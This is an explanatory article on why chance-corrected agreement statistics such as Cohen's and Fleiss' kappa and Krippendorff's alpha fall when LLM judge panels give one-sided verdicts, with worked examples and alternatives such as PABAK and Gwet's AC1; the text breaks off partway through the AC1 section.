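# Why LLM judge panels seem to disagree most when one answer clearly wins

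## How agreement in a judge panel is measured

Researchers who have several language models grade the same answers usually report the graders' agreement as one number, most often a form of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) had three models grade chatbots' accounts of political parties' positions. The three were most often unanimous on one set of grading questions, at 93 per cent of items, but that set had the lowest kappa, 0.29.

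### Judges, panels and verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates another model's output. People began using LLM judges because free-form answers are hard to mark mechanically. A program that searches for the exact text of the reference answer will fail a correct answer that writes the date in a different order, and human grading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes the method and includes prompts that tell a model to act as an impartial judge and either rate one answer from 1 to 10 or compare two.

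A judge panel is two or more LLM judges giving verdicts on the same items. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel instead of a single large judge, usually GPT-4 at the time. The panel had three smaller models from three companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), and a majority vote decided the verdict on questions with a known right answer. One motive was to reduce bias. On a set of hard prompts, GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked it fourth. The other motive was cost, since running all three small models was seven to eight times cheaper than running GPT-4.

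Agreement among judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, whichever formula a researcher uses to express it, because judges can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' mistakes overlapped so much that Kohli estimates the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 items and matched the human majority on 290 of those, or 91 per cent. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on practically all the items they agreed on.

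Verdicts mostly take one of two forms. In pass-or-fail grading, the judge sees one answer, sometimes next to a reference answer, and decides whether it meets a criterion. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many pairwise set-ups also allow a tie. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an audit of 24 papers on LLM judges, found that researchers almost never present their handling of ties as a deliberate choice. Once a researcher has dealt with the ties, both forms yield two-category data, so the same algebra applies to both.

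### Observed agreement and unanimity

The simplest measure is observed agreement (Po), which is the share of judge pairs that gave the same verdict on an item, averaged over all items. A stricter measure is the unanimity rate, the share of items on which every judge gave the same verdict.

With two judges these are the same number. With three, each item yields three pairs. If all three judges pass an answer, all three pairs agree; if one judge dissents, only the pair formed by the other two agrees, and the item scores one third. Two categories allow no other outcome, so for a panel of three

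Po = U + (1 − U)/3,

where U is the unanimity rate. Suppose such a panel is unanimous on 90 of 100 answers and splits two to one on the other ten. The unanimity rate is 0.90, but 280 of the 300 pairs agree, and Po is 0.933.

The gap between the unanimity rate and Po can be much wider in a larger panel. If one of nine judges dissents on every item, the unanimity rate is zero, but 28 of the 36 pairs of judges still agree on each item, so Po is 0.78. This makes unanimity rates hard to compare across panels of different sizes. Commonly used chance-corrected coefficients start from Po.

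### Why researchers correct for chance

Judges can agree by chance. Two judges who toss fair coins will give the same pass-or-fail verdict half the time, and two who pick at random among five categories will match a fifth of the time. Agreement of 60 per cent is therefore only slightly above chance on the first scale but well above it on the second.

A judge that always gives the same verdict is a worse problem. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a criterion that only 10 answers in 100 meet, and a judge that marks every answer as failing it. This judge agrees with the true labels on 90 per cent of the answers but finds none of the 10 that meet the criterion. Chance correction gives such a judge a score of zero, as intended.

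The usual coefficients share one form:

coefficient = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe).

Pe is chance agreement, the agreement expected if the judges' ratings did not depend on the items. The denominator, 1 − Pe, is the most agreement beyond chance that is possible, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the judges reached. The result is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often, with a minimum of −Pe/(1 − Pe).

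*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) describes Pe as a hypothetical probability under some set of "baseline constraints". The coefficients differ mainly in which constraints they impose.

### Four definitions of chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two judges. If one judge passes a share p₁ of the answers and the other a share p₂, then

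Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each passed answers at random, at its own pass rate.

Scott's pi, from 1955, calculates the agreement expected by chance from the pooled verdicts of the two judges. If p is the share of passes among all verdicts, then Pe = p² + (1 − p)². This treats the judges as interchangeable, so pi is lower when one judge is stricter than the other. Cohen's baseline allows for that difference by using each judge's own pass rate.

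Fleiss' kappa (1971) extends the pooled version to any number of judges. Po is the average agreement over all pairs of judges, and Pe is calculated from the pooled verdict rates. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha turns the calculation round and works with disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

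alpha = 1 − Do/De,

where Do is observed disagreement, or 1 − Po when no verdicts are missing. For the expected disagreement De, imagine all the verdicts from all the judges in one bag. Draw two of them without putting the first one back; De is the probability that they differ. Alpha also copes with missing verdicts and with ordered scales, which is a large part of its appeal. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard for content analysis, the field in which trained readers sort texts into categories.

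In Krippendorff's two-observer example, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. Meg labels two items 1, Owen labels four items 1, and they agree on six of the ten, so Po is 0.60. Krippendorff reports alpha; the other values follow from the definitions above.

| Coefficient | Where chance comes from | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each observer's own rate of 1s (0.2 and 0.4) | 0.560 | 0.091 |
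| Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa | The pooled rate of 1s (0.3) | 0.580 | 0.048 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two draws from the pooled labels, without replacement | 0.558 | 0.095 |

All the values are low because two people assigning 1s at random at these rates would agree on 56 to 58 per cent of the items.

### Why alpha and Fleiss' kappa nearly coincide

Alpha is twice the size of Fleiss' kappa in the table, but only because ten items are so few. For complete two-category data with N items and R judges, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation:

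alpha = κF + (1 − κF)/(NR),

where κF is Fleiss' kappa. It comes from the bag. Drawing without replacement makes De slightly larger than the pooled chance disagreement, namely (1 − Pe) × NR/(NR − 1), and putting that into 1 − Do/De gives the formula after some rearrangement. For Meg and Owen, NR is 20 and Fleiss' kappa to four decimals is 0.0476, so alpha is 0.0476 + 0.9524/20 = 0.0952, which matches the table.

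The extra term is negligible in an evaluation of realistic size. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that with 100 items, three judges and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is higher by about 0.0013. Peters and colleagues' figure of 0.29 rests on 56,985 items, so the difference would appear in the sixth decimal place. A researcher who gets a low Fleiss' kappa will therefore get almost the same score from alpha. Correlation coefficients don't solve the problem either, because the average correlation across pairs of judges equals Fleiss' kappa whenever all the judges pass the same share of answers.

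Current papers often report more than one of these figures. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests a system that writes literature surveys, reports Cohen's kappa for pairs of graders and Fleiss' kappa for whole panels. Reporting both is sensible because a judge that disagrees with the rest can show up in the pairwise figures but not in the panel figure. But the two measures are closely related, so they are not independent evidence.

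### A balanced example

Take two judges who compare answers from model A and model B on 100 prompts. Both prefer A on 45 prompts and both prefer B on another 45. They split on the remaining ten, five each way. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each judge chose A half the time, so

Pe = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50

and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Chance accounts for 50 of the 100 possible agreements, and the judges achieved 40 of the other 50, or 0.80. Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK are also 0.80, and alpha is 0.801. Researchers often recommend AC1 and PABAK for one-sided data, but when the verdicts divide evenly between the categories, the choice of coefficient hardly changes the result.

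### What counts as a high value

Whether 0.80 is good depends on the scale used to interpret it. On the best-known scale, from Landis and Koch, a kappa below zero is poor, 0 to 0.20 is slight, up to 0.40 is fair, up to 0.60 is moderate, up to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

Landis and Koch introduced these bands to keep the wording consistent in a single worked example, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43 per cent of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48 per cent of the 69 from New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. In later work, Verga and colleagues, who note that opinions vary, call a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, while Landis and Koch call it substantial.

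The diagnoses in that example were also fairly well spread. The largest share for any class was 56 per cent, in one neurologist's verdicts on one group of patients. The example therefore didn't test how well the labels work when nearly all verdicts fall into one class.

Researchers customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667. These thresholds come from content analysis. They are a convention about how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept, so the minimum should be higher where a mistake would do serious harm. Researchers now use them in AI evaluation too. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labelled responses to political prompts as neutral or not, and their alpha of 0.72 exceeded a "minimum acceptable threshold of 0.67". When they labelled which way each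 response leaned, using three categories, their alpha was 0.65, just below the threshold.

Roughly 60 of the 100 responses in one set, and 100 of the 160 in the other, failed the neutrality check, so the labels were not very lopsided. The threshold, like the Landis–Koch bands, was not derived for one-sided data and does not adjust for how the verdicts divide, so it is easier to defend for these labels than for a panel that passes nearly everything.

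## Why chance correction lowers the figure when verdicts are one-sided

Suppose two judges compare answers from model A and model B on 100 prompts, and A is much better. Both judges prefer A on 95 prompts and B on one. They disagree on the other four, with each judge preferring A on two. A second pair of judges compares two evenly matched models, also called A and B, on 100 prompts. Both prefer A on 40 prompts and B on another 40. They disagree on the other 20, with each judge preferring A on ten.

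| | One-sided pair | Balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 95 | 40 |
| Both prefer B | 1 | 40 |
| Split | 4 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9418 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The one-sided pair disagrees a fifth as often as the other pair, yet its kappa is about half as high. This is the prevalence paradox, in which kappa or alpha is low despite high observed agreement because nearly all the verdicts fall into one category.

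The arithmetic is easier to see from the side of disagreement. Subtracting kappa from 1 gives

1 − kappa = (1 − Po)/(1 − Pe),

which is the disagreement that occurred divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the balanced pair, chance predicts 50 splits in 100 and the judges had 20, or 40 per cent of that. In the one-sided pair each judge chose A on 97 prompts. Two judges who chose A at random at that rate would split on only 5.82 prompts in 100. Four splits are 69 per cent of 5.82, so kappa is 0.31.

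Most of that 0.31 depends on the single prompt where both judges preferred B. If both had preferred A there, they would still have agreed on 96 prompts, but kappa would be −0.02. With two joint B verdicts and the same four splits, it would be 0.48, and with five it would be 0.69. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens) describes kappa as "precarious" when the categories are very uneven, because small changes in the data then change kappa a lot, and its standard error is typically large as a result.

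### The prevalence index and the bias index

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated two influences on kappa in 1993, and *Kappa Variations*, a set of online notes, follows their treatment. Let a be the share of items on which both judges choose A and d the share on which both choose B. Let b be the share on which only the first judge chooses A, and c the share on which only the second does. Then

PI = a − d and BI = b − c.

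The prevalence index (PI) is 0 when the agreed verdicts divide evenly and close to 1 or −1 when nearly all of them fall in one category. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two judges' rates of choosing A.

The first judge chooses A at a rate p₁ = a + b and the second at a rate p₂ = a + c. Since the four shares add up to 1, p₁ + p₂ = 1 + PI, while p₁ − p₂ = BI. Therefore

2p₁ − 1 = PI + BI and 2p₂ − 1 = PI − BI.

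Cohen's chance agreement, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), is the same thing as ½[1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)]. Substituting the two expressions gives

Pe = ½(1 + PI² − BI²),

and putting that into (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe) gives

kappa = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²)/(1 − PI² + BI²).

When the two judges choose A equally often, BI is 0 and the formula subtracts PI² from both the numerator and the denominator. The numerator is smaller, so it shrinks by a larger proportion and kappa falls. For the one-sided pair, PI is 0.94 and PI² is 0.8836, so kappa is 0.0364/0.1164, or 0.31. For the balanced pair, PI is 0 and kappa is 2Po − 1, which is the formula for PABAK in every table. Kappa is zero when PI² equals 2Po − 1 and negative when PI² is larger.

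If Po is 1, the numerator and denominator of kappa are equal, so kappa is 1 however lopsided the verdicts are, provided both categories occur. One-sided verdicts therefore don't lower kappa by themselves, but they make each disagreement lower it more.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, reanalysed gradings by two veterinary ophthalmologists who had examined 60 dogs for an eye abnormality. Each grading amounted to a yes or no on whether the dog should breed. For the left eyes, both examiners said yes to 52 dogs and no to one, and they disagreed on seven. Observed agreement (Po) was 0.88, the prevalence index was 0.85 and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the agreed cases to 27 yeses and 26 noes and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

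The right eyes' data were nearly as lopsided, with 51 joint yeses, six joint noes and one split, yet their kappa was 0.91. So prevalence explains only part of the gap in kappa between the two eyes. If the left eyes had the right eyes' prevalence index and nothing else in the formula changed, their kappa would rise only to 0.42. The rest of the gap arises because the examiners disagreed on seven left eyes but only one right eye.

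### Why judges with unequal verdict rates can score higher

BI² enters the formula with the opposite sign to PI². Judges who choose A at different rates have lower chance agreement, so their kappa is higher for the same Po and PI, which is the second paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) recount in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* that Feinstein and Cicchetti tied one paradox to the balance of the judges' totals and the other to their symmetry.

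*A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (Warrens, 2010) proves the second effect for any number of categories. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) examines the two-category case in more detail. In two of its example tables, the raters agree that a trait is present in 60 per cent of cases and absent in 20 per cent. Kappa is 0.52 if each rater finds the trait in a different half of the remaining cases, and 0.55 if one rater finds it in all of them and the other in none.

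The quantity PI² − BI² equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), so its sign depends on which side of one half each judge's rate falls. Kappa is below 2Po − 1 if both judges favour the same category, exactly 2Po − 1 if one judge uses the two categories equally often, and higher if the judges favour opposite categories. In three of Warrens's tables with a Po of 0.80, one for each case, kappa is 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62 respectively. Warrens adds that judges rarely favour opposite categories in practice, since researchers usually employ experts or train their raters.

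The second paradox hardly matters for a judge panel with high agreement. The bias index can't exceed the share of items on which the judges split, so at a Po of 0.96, BI² is at most 0.0016. If all four of the one-sided pair's splits go in the same direction, kappa rises only from 0.313 to 0.322. Judges whose rates differ a lot also can't agree on everything, so in practice bias tends to lower both Po and chance agreement.

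The bias term is also specific to Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa pools the verdicts, so its chance agreement for two judges is ½(1 + PI²), which doesn't include BI. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are therefore subject to the prevalence paradox but not the second paradox.

### The same judges on different sets of items

Moving items between cells while Po stays fixed shows how the formula behaves. It doesn't show what would happen to a given pair of judges, who bring a certain level of skill to whatever items they receive. For that, suppose every item has a true verdict. On a share π of the items A really is better. A judge recognises these with a probability called sensitivity, and recognises the items where B is better with a probability called specificity. Suppose too that the two judges are equally skilled and make their mistakes independently. Each then chooses A at the rate

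m = π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity).

If the judges ignored the items and chose A at random at this rate, both would choose A with probability m². Real judges both choose A more often than that, because some items are more likely to get an A verdict than others. The excess is the variance of that likelihood across items. The likelihood takes only two values, namely the sensitivity where A is better and 1 − specificity where B is better, so its variance is

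C = π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The judges therefore both choose A with probability m² + C. By the same reasoning they both choose B with probability (1 − m)² + C. Observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by 2C. The room above chance, 1 − Pe, is 2m(1 − m). Dividing one by the other gives

kappa = π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²/(m(1 − m)).

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, derived this formula for medical diagnosis. Applied to two judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of item, it gives these values:

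| Items on which A is really better | Observed agreement | Share of verdicts for A | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 74% | 0.615 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 86% | 0.759 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 89.2% | 0.807 | 0.07 |

Observed agreement is 0.82 in every row, because on any item the judges are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01. Kappa falls by nearly nine tenths from the first row to the last, although the judges are equally accurate in both.

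A B verdict is less likely to be correct when A is better on most prompts. With 1,000 prompts and A better on 950 of them, each judge gives 140 B verdicts, of which 45 are correct and 95 are mistakes on prompts where A was better. Because the two judges mostly make their mistakes on different prompts, the second judge also chooses B on only 50 of the first judge's 140, or 36 per cent. When the first judge chooses A, the second chooses B 10.5 per cent of the time. Kappa is the difference between those two rates, about 0.25. If each answer were better on half the prompts, the rates would be 82 and 18 per cent, and kappa would be 0.64. Kraemer interprets kappa the same way for diagnoses, as the difference in the expected risk of a positive diagnosis between patients a rater has classed as positive and those the rater has classed as negative.

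So the low kappa correctly reflects that, on these items, one judge's vote for B only weakly predicts the other's. But a pair of judges with a higher kappa on a different set of items is not necessarily more accurate.

Kraemer's example was a diagnosis with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 for a condition that 5 per cent of patients have, which gives a kappa of 0.448. Kraemer thought it hard to name any medical procedure more accurate than this, and argued that the apparently "poor" reliability would reflect low prevalence, not error. (The Landis–Koch bands class 0.448 as moderate, but the argument doesn't depend on the label.) *Kappa and base rates*, a paper from the Center of Alcohol Studies at Rutgers, credits the finding to Kraemer and to Grove and colleagues, who recommended in 1981 that researchers not use kappa at a base rate of 0.05 or less. As the paper points out, that advice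 ruled out reliability tests in most samples of the general population.

The term sensitivity + specificity − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 0.80 in every row of the table, since it doesn't depend on how many items favour A. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for evaluating an LLM judge. But J requires known correct verdicts, and researchers often use a judge panel because they have none.

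Kappa peaks at an even split of good and bad answers when sensitivity and specificity are equal, as in the table, but it can peak elsewhere when they differ. Take two lenient judges who recognise 99 per cent of good answers but only 80 per cent of bad ones. Kraemer's formula gives them a kappa of 0.65 when half the answers are good, 0.71 when 80 per cent are, 0.63 at 95 per cent and 0.35 at 99 per cent. Kappa falls much later here because these judges rarely fail a good answer, so their few fail verdicts are mostly right. How low kappa goes on a one-sided set depends heavily on how often judges wrongly give the minority verdict. No fixed threshold can therefore be right for every panel, including the 60 per cent prevalence above which Zec, Soriani and colleagues consider the paradox evident in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017).

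Two of the assumptions may not hold. Real LLM judges often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, and shared mistakes raise kappa above the formula's value without making the judges more accurate. Many pass-or-fail verdicts also divide a continuous scale of quality, so the items may not fall into two distinct classes. Kraemer considered that case too, using high blood pressure as the example. A measurement with a reliability of 0.70, usually acceptable for a numerical scale, yields a kappa of at most 0.494 when the scale is turned into a yes-or-no diagnosis. Kappa reaches that maximum when the cutoff is in the middle of the population and falls as the cutoff moves towards either end, so one-sided verdicts lower kappa under this model as well.

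### When no item gets two minority verdicts

The earlier panel of three, which is unanimous on 90 of 100 answers and splits two to one on the other ten, has a Po of 0.933. If the unanimous verdicts are 45 passes and 45 fails, and the dissents are also half passes and half fails, Fleiss' kappa is 0.87. In the extreme case, where all 90 unanimous verdicts are passes and each of the ten dissents is a lone fail, kappa is −0.03.

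The second value follows from a general rule. Suppose R judges grade N items, the majority verdict is always "pass", and at most one judge dissents on each item. If k items have a dissenter, the share of fails among all verdicts is q = k/(NR).

Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, write Fleiss' kappa out in pairs of raters, which makes the proof short. A lone dissenter disagrees with each of the R − 1 other judges, and a panel has R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so a share 2/R of the pairs disagree on that item. Averaging over all N items,

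1 − Po = (k/N)(2/R) = 2q.

Two verdicts drawn at random from the pooled rates differ with probability

1 − Pe = 2q(1 − q).

Dividing the first by the second and subtracting the result from 1 gives

Fleiss' kappa = 1 − 1/(1 − q) = −q/(1 − q).

In the example, q is 10/300 and kappa is −0.034. The formula no longer contains the number of judges or the number of items.

As dissents get rarer, this kappa approaches 0, not 1. If a panel of three passes everything except for a single dissent in 100 items, its Fleiss' kappa is −0.003. With no dissents at all, kappa is undefined. A nine-judge panel with one dissenter on every item gets −0.125, the lowest score possible for a panel of nine that meets the condition. The negative sign here means only that no two judges gave the rare verdict on the same item, which would usually happen by chance when there are few such verdicts. Researchers usually read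 a negative kappa as agreement worse than chance, so these scores can look more alarming than they are.

Alpha behaves almost identically. Inserting this kappa into Rao and Callison-Burch's conversion formula gives

alpha = −(k − 1)/(NR − k),

which is −0.031 for the ten dissents and exactly 0 for a single dissent.

If the three judges with ten lone dissents had all failed one of the 90 answers they passed, their Po would still be 0.933, but their kappa would rise to 0.20. A slightly different sample of answers could easily produce either kappa.

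### Kappas of zero and kappas that do not exist

When every verdict is the same, Po and Pe are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Alpha is also undefined because observed and expected disagreement are both zero, though some analysts report it as 1 by convention.

When one rater always gives the same verdict and the other varies, Cohen's kappa is exactly 0. Suppose the first rater always says yes and the second says yes with probability p₂. They agree only when the second says yes, so observed agreement, Po, is p₂. Chance agreement is 1 × p₂ + 0 × (1 − p₂), which is also p₂. Kappa's numerator, observed minus chance agreement, is therefore zero whether the second rater says yes 98 per cent of the time or 8 per cent.

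Both cases occur in one small validation study in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The paper tests whether language models change their verdicts on moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum after another model rewrites them, for instance by changing a trivial detail or switching to the third person. Two human reviewers first checked 100 of the rewrites against five yes-or-no questions. The paper gives the agreement rate and each reviewer's share of yeses, which is enough to work out the counts.

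| Question | Agreement | Both yes | Both no | Split | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core conflict preserved | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Target feature changed | 98% | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Text coherent | 96% | 95 | 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Overall pass | 94% | 94 | 0 | 6 | −0.02 |
| Unintended changes | 75% | 1 | 74 | 25 | −0.04 |

On the second question, one reviewer said yes to all 100 texts and the other to 98. They agreed on 98 per cent of the texts, but kappa is zero because chance agreement is also 98 per cent. For both coherence and overall pass, one reviewer said yes to 99 per cent of the texts and the other to 95 per cent, which gives a chance agreement of 0.941. The reviewers disagreed on four texts for coherence, giving a kappa of 0.32, and on six for overall pass, giving a kappa of −0.02.

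Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the pattern to the "kappa paradox", meaning high agreement with extreme base rates. That explanation fits four of the questions but fits the last one poorly. One reviewer found unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in eight, but only one text was on both lists. Random picks at those rates would have overlapped on about 1.5 texts. The reviewers therefore showed no sign of recognising the same unintended changes, and the kappa of −0.04 describes that fairly. The kappa in the row above is similar, at −0.02, but it rests on a single "no" from one reviewer and five from the other.

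How the undefined case is handled can change the average considerably. The study's mean kappa is 0.07 and its mean alpha is 0.24, but the alpha average counts the question with identical verdicts as 1.00, while the kappa average leaves it out. Without that question, the mean alpha would be 0.05.

Pairs with a kappa of zero can also lower a panel's average. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, including whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators chose "community" for four, none and six trials. Zec and colleagues report an observed agreement of 0.842 and a kappa of 0.042. Both figures can be reproduced exactly by assuming that the two evaluators who used "community" chose it for the same trial only once. All three evaluators would then have agreed on 48 of the 57 trials, or 0.842. Two of the three pairs include the evaluator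 who never chose "community", so their Cohen's kappas are zero. The remaining pair would have a kappa of 0.126, making the average 0.042. If this reconstruction is right, the reported agreement is the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed. Po averaged over pairs would be 0.895, so the gap between agreement and kappa would be even wider than the published figures suggest.

### Kappa describes a set of items

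Kappa describes a panel's verdicts on a set of prompts, so a single clear win has no meaningful kappa. If a panel compares two answers to one prompt and every judge prefers the same one, kappa for that prompt is undefined. If one of three judges dissents, Fleiss' kappa for that prompt is −0.5, regardless of the prompt or which judge dissents. Kappa falls when one outcome dominates the set, however clear the individual cases are. If A won clearly on half the prompts and B won clearly on the other half, kappa would be very high.

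*Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) shows that kappa can change with the set of cases even when the two sources of information stay the same. Chen and colleagues compared diagnosis codes with reviewers' readings of the medical charts for a random sample of 4,008 hospital stays, 6 per cent of which had a code for congestive heart failure. The two sources agreed on 97 per cent of stays, and kappa was 0.76. When they compared only the 254 stays with the code and 254 without it, agreement fell to 95 per cent but kappa rose to 0.89.

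Agreement fell because about one in ten of the coded cases had no support in the chart, and coded cases now made up half the sample. Kappa rose because chance agreement dropped from 0.86 to 0.50. The codes and charts had not changed. The balanced sample describes a population in which half of all patients have the code, so it is no more correct than the random one. Erdmann and colleagues list nonrandom sampling among the common errors in agreement studies because it can bias the estimate substantially.

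Pooling produces the same effect in an LLM evaluation. If the two judges with 90 per cent accuracy grade one benchmark on which 95 per cent of answers are good and another of the same size on which 95 per cent are bad, their kappa is 0.25 on each benchmark but 0.64 over both together. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a grading rubric with two criteria, one that 80 per cent of answers meet and one that 5 per cent meet, with kappas of 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.55, but they put the pooled figure near 0.85. A reader who sees only one of these numbers needs to know which verdicts went into it.

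For pairwise comparisons, how the researcher labels the verdicts can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Suppose A's answer came first on half of the one-sided pair's prompts, with the wins and the splits divided evenly between the two positions. The verdicts give a kappa of 0.31 if the researcher records them as "A wins" or "B wins". If the researcher instead records them as "first answer wins" or "second answer wins", they divide 50–50, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.92.

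## Alternative coefficients computed on the same verdicts

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that stay high when verdicts are one-sided. A simple way to compare them is to compute each one for the one-sided pair of judges, who both chose A 95 times, both chose B once, and split twice in each direction (Po = 0.96).

Kappa, PABAK and AC1 each equal 1 minus the ratio of observed splits to splits expected by chance. The judges split four times in 100, and only the expected rate, 1 − Pe, differs between the coefficients. It is 5.82 in 100 for kappa, 50 for PABAK and 94.18 for AC1. The four observed splits are 69, 8 and 4 per cent of those figures, so kappa is 0.31, PABAK is 0.92 and AC1 is 0.96.

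### PABAK and the fair coin

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at one half, whatever the verdicts are. It is the kappa the two judges would have had if they had disagreed just as often but their agreed verdicts had been evenly divided, with 48 for A and 48 for B. PABAK therefore describes a hypothetical set of prompts.

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published this coefficient as S in 1954, Holley and Guilford published it as the G-index in 1964, and Brennan and Prediger proposed it again in 1981. It sets chance agreement at 1/q, where q is the number of categories. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, trace this to the assumption that judges acting by chance would use every category equally often. Brennan and Prediger defend an even spread as the best model of chance for someone who doesn't know in advance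 how the items divide. Artstein and Poesio reply that a researcher can estimate the division afterwards from the verdicts, as pi and kappa do.

For two categories, PABAK is 2Po − 1, so it depends only on the observed agreement, Po. A value of 0 means the judges agreed as often as they would by tossing coins, but PABAK doesn't show which verdicts they agreed on.

### How Gwet derived AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa and pi treat every verdict as a possible guess. Gwet argues that judges guess only when they are unsure, so chance agreement should include only matches in which at least one judge was guessing. In Gwet's model, a judge guesses by tossing a fair coin on an unknown share of the items and gets the rest right.

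Chance agreement is then the product of two probabilities. One is the probability that the judges match, given that at least one of them guessed. A fair coin matches anything half the time, so this is ½. The other is the probability that at least one of them guessed, which the verdicts don't reveal. Gwet approximates it by how evenly the verdicts divide. If p is the share of all verdicts that favour A, the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which can be at most ¼. Dividing the variance by its maximum gives 4p(1 − p), and so

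Pe = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p).

For the one-sided pair, p is 0.97, the estimated probability of a guess is 0.116 and Pe is 0.058. AC1 is therefore (0.96 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058), or 0.96.

Scott's pi pools the verdicts in the same way as AC1, but its chance term is p² + (1 − p)². That equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), so with two categories the chance terms of pi and AC1 add up to 1. Each coefficient divides the observed rate of splits by one minus its chance term and subtracts the result from 1, which means that AC1's divisor is pi's chance term. As verdicts become more one-sided, pi's divisor falls from 0.5 towards 0, while AC1's rises from 0.5 towards 1. If Po stays the same, pi therefore falls and AC1 rises. AC1 equals PABAK, 2Po − 1, when the verdicts are evenly divided and approaches Po as one category takes them all, so it always lies between PABAK and observed agreement.

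Kraemer's example of an accurate diagnosis, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, fits Gwet's model exactly. A doctor who is certain in 90 per cent of cases and tosses a coin in the rest will be right 95 per cent of the time. Gwet removes the cases in which two such doctors match through guessing, and defines their true reliability as the share of the remaining cases in which neither guessed. That share is 0.81/0.905, or 0.895. When 5 per cent of patients have the condition, AC1 is 0.885, PABAK is 0.81 and kappa is 0.448. When half of them have it, all three coefficients are 0.81. AC1 therefore also changes with prevalence, and it is closest to Gwet's true reliability when the cases are most one-sided.

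Gwet also ran simulations with 95 per cent of items in one category, drawing 500 samples at each of several sizes between 20 and 100 items. When both raters guessed on 5 per cent of items, AC1 averaged less than 1 per cent below the true value, the G-index 4 to 5 per cent below and kappa 32 to 39 per cent below. When one rater guessed on 20 per cent, AC1 was 1 to 2 per cent below, the G-index about 12 per cent and kappa 56 to 60 per cent. However, Gwet used the same model to simulate the raters and to define true reliability. The results therefore show that AC1 works well if unsure judges choose between the categories with equal probability, but they are no evidence that real judges do so.

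### AC1 for panels and longer scales

For several judges, Po is again the agreement averaged over all pairs of judges. With q categories, where pₖ is the share of all verdicts in category k, Gwet's chance term becomes

Pe = [1/(q − 1)] × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

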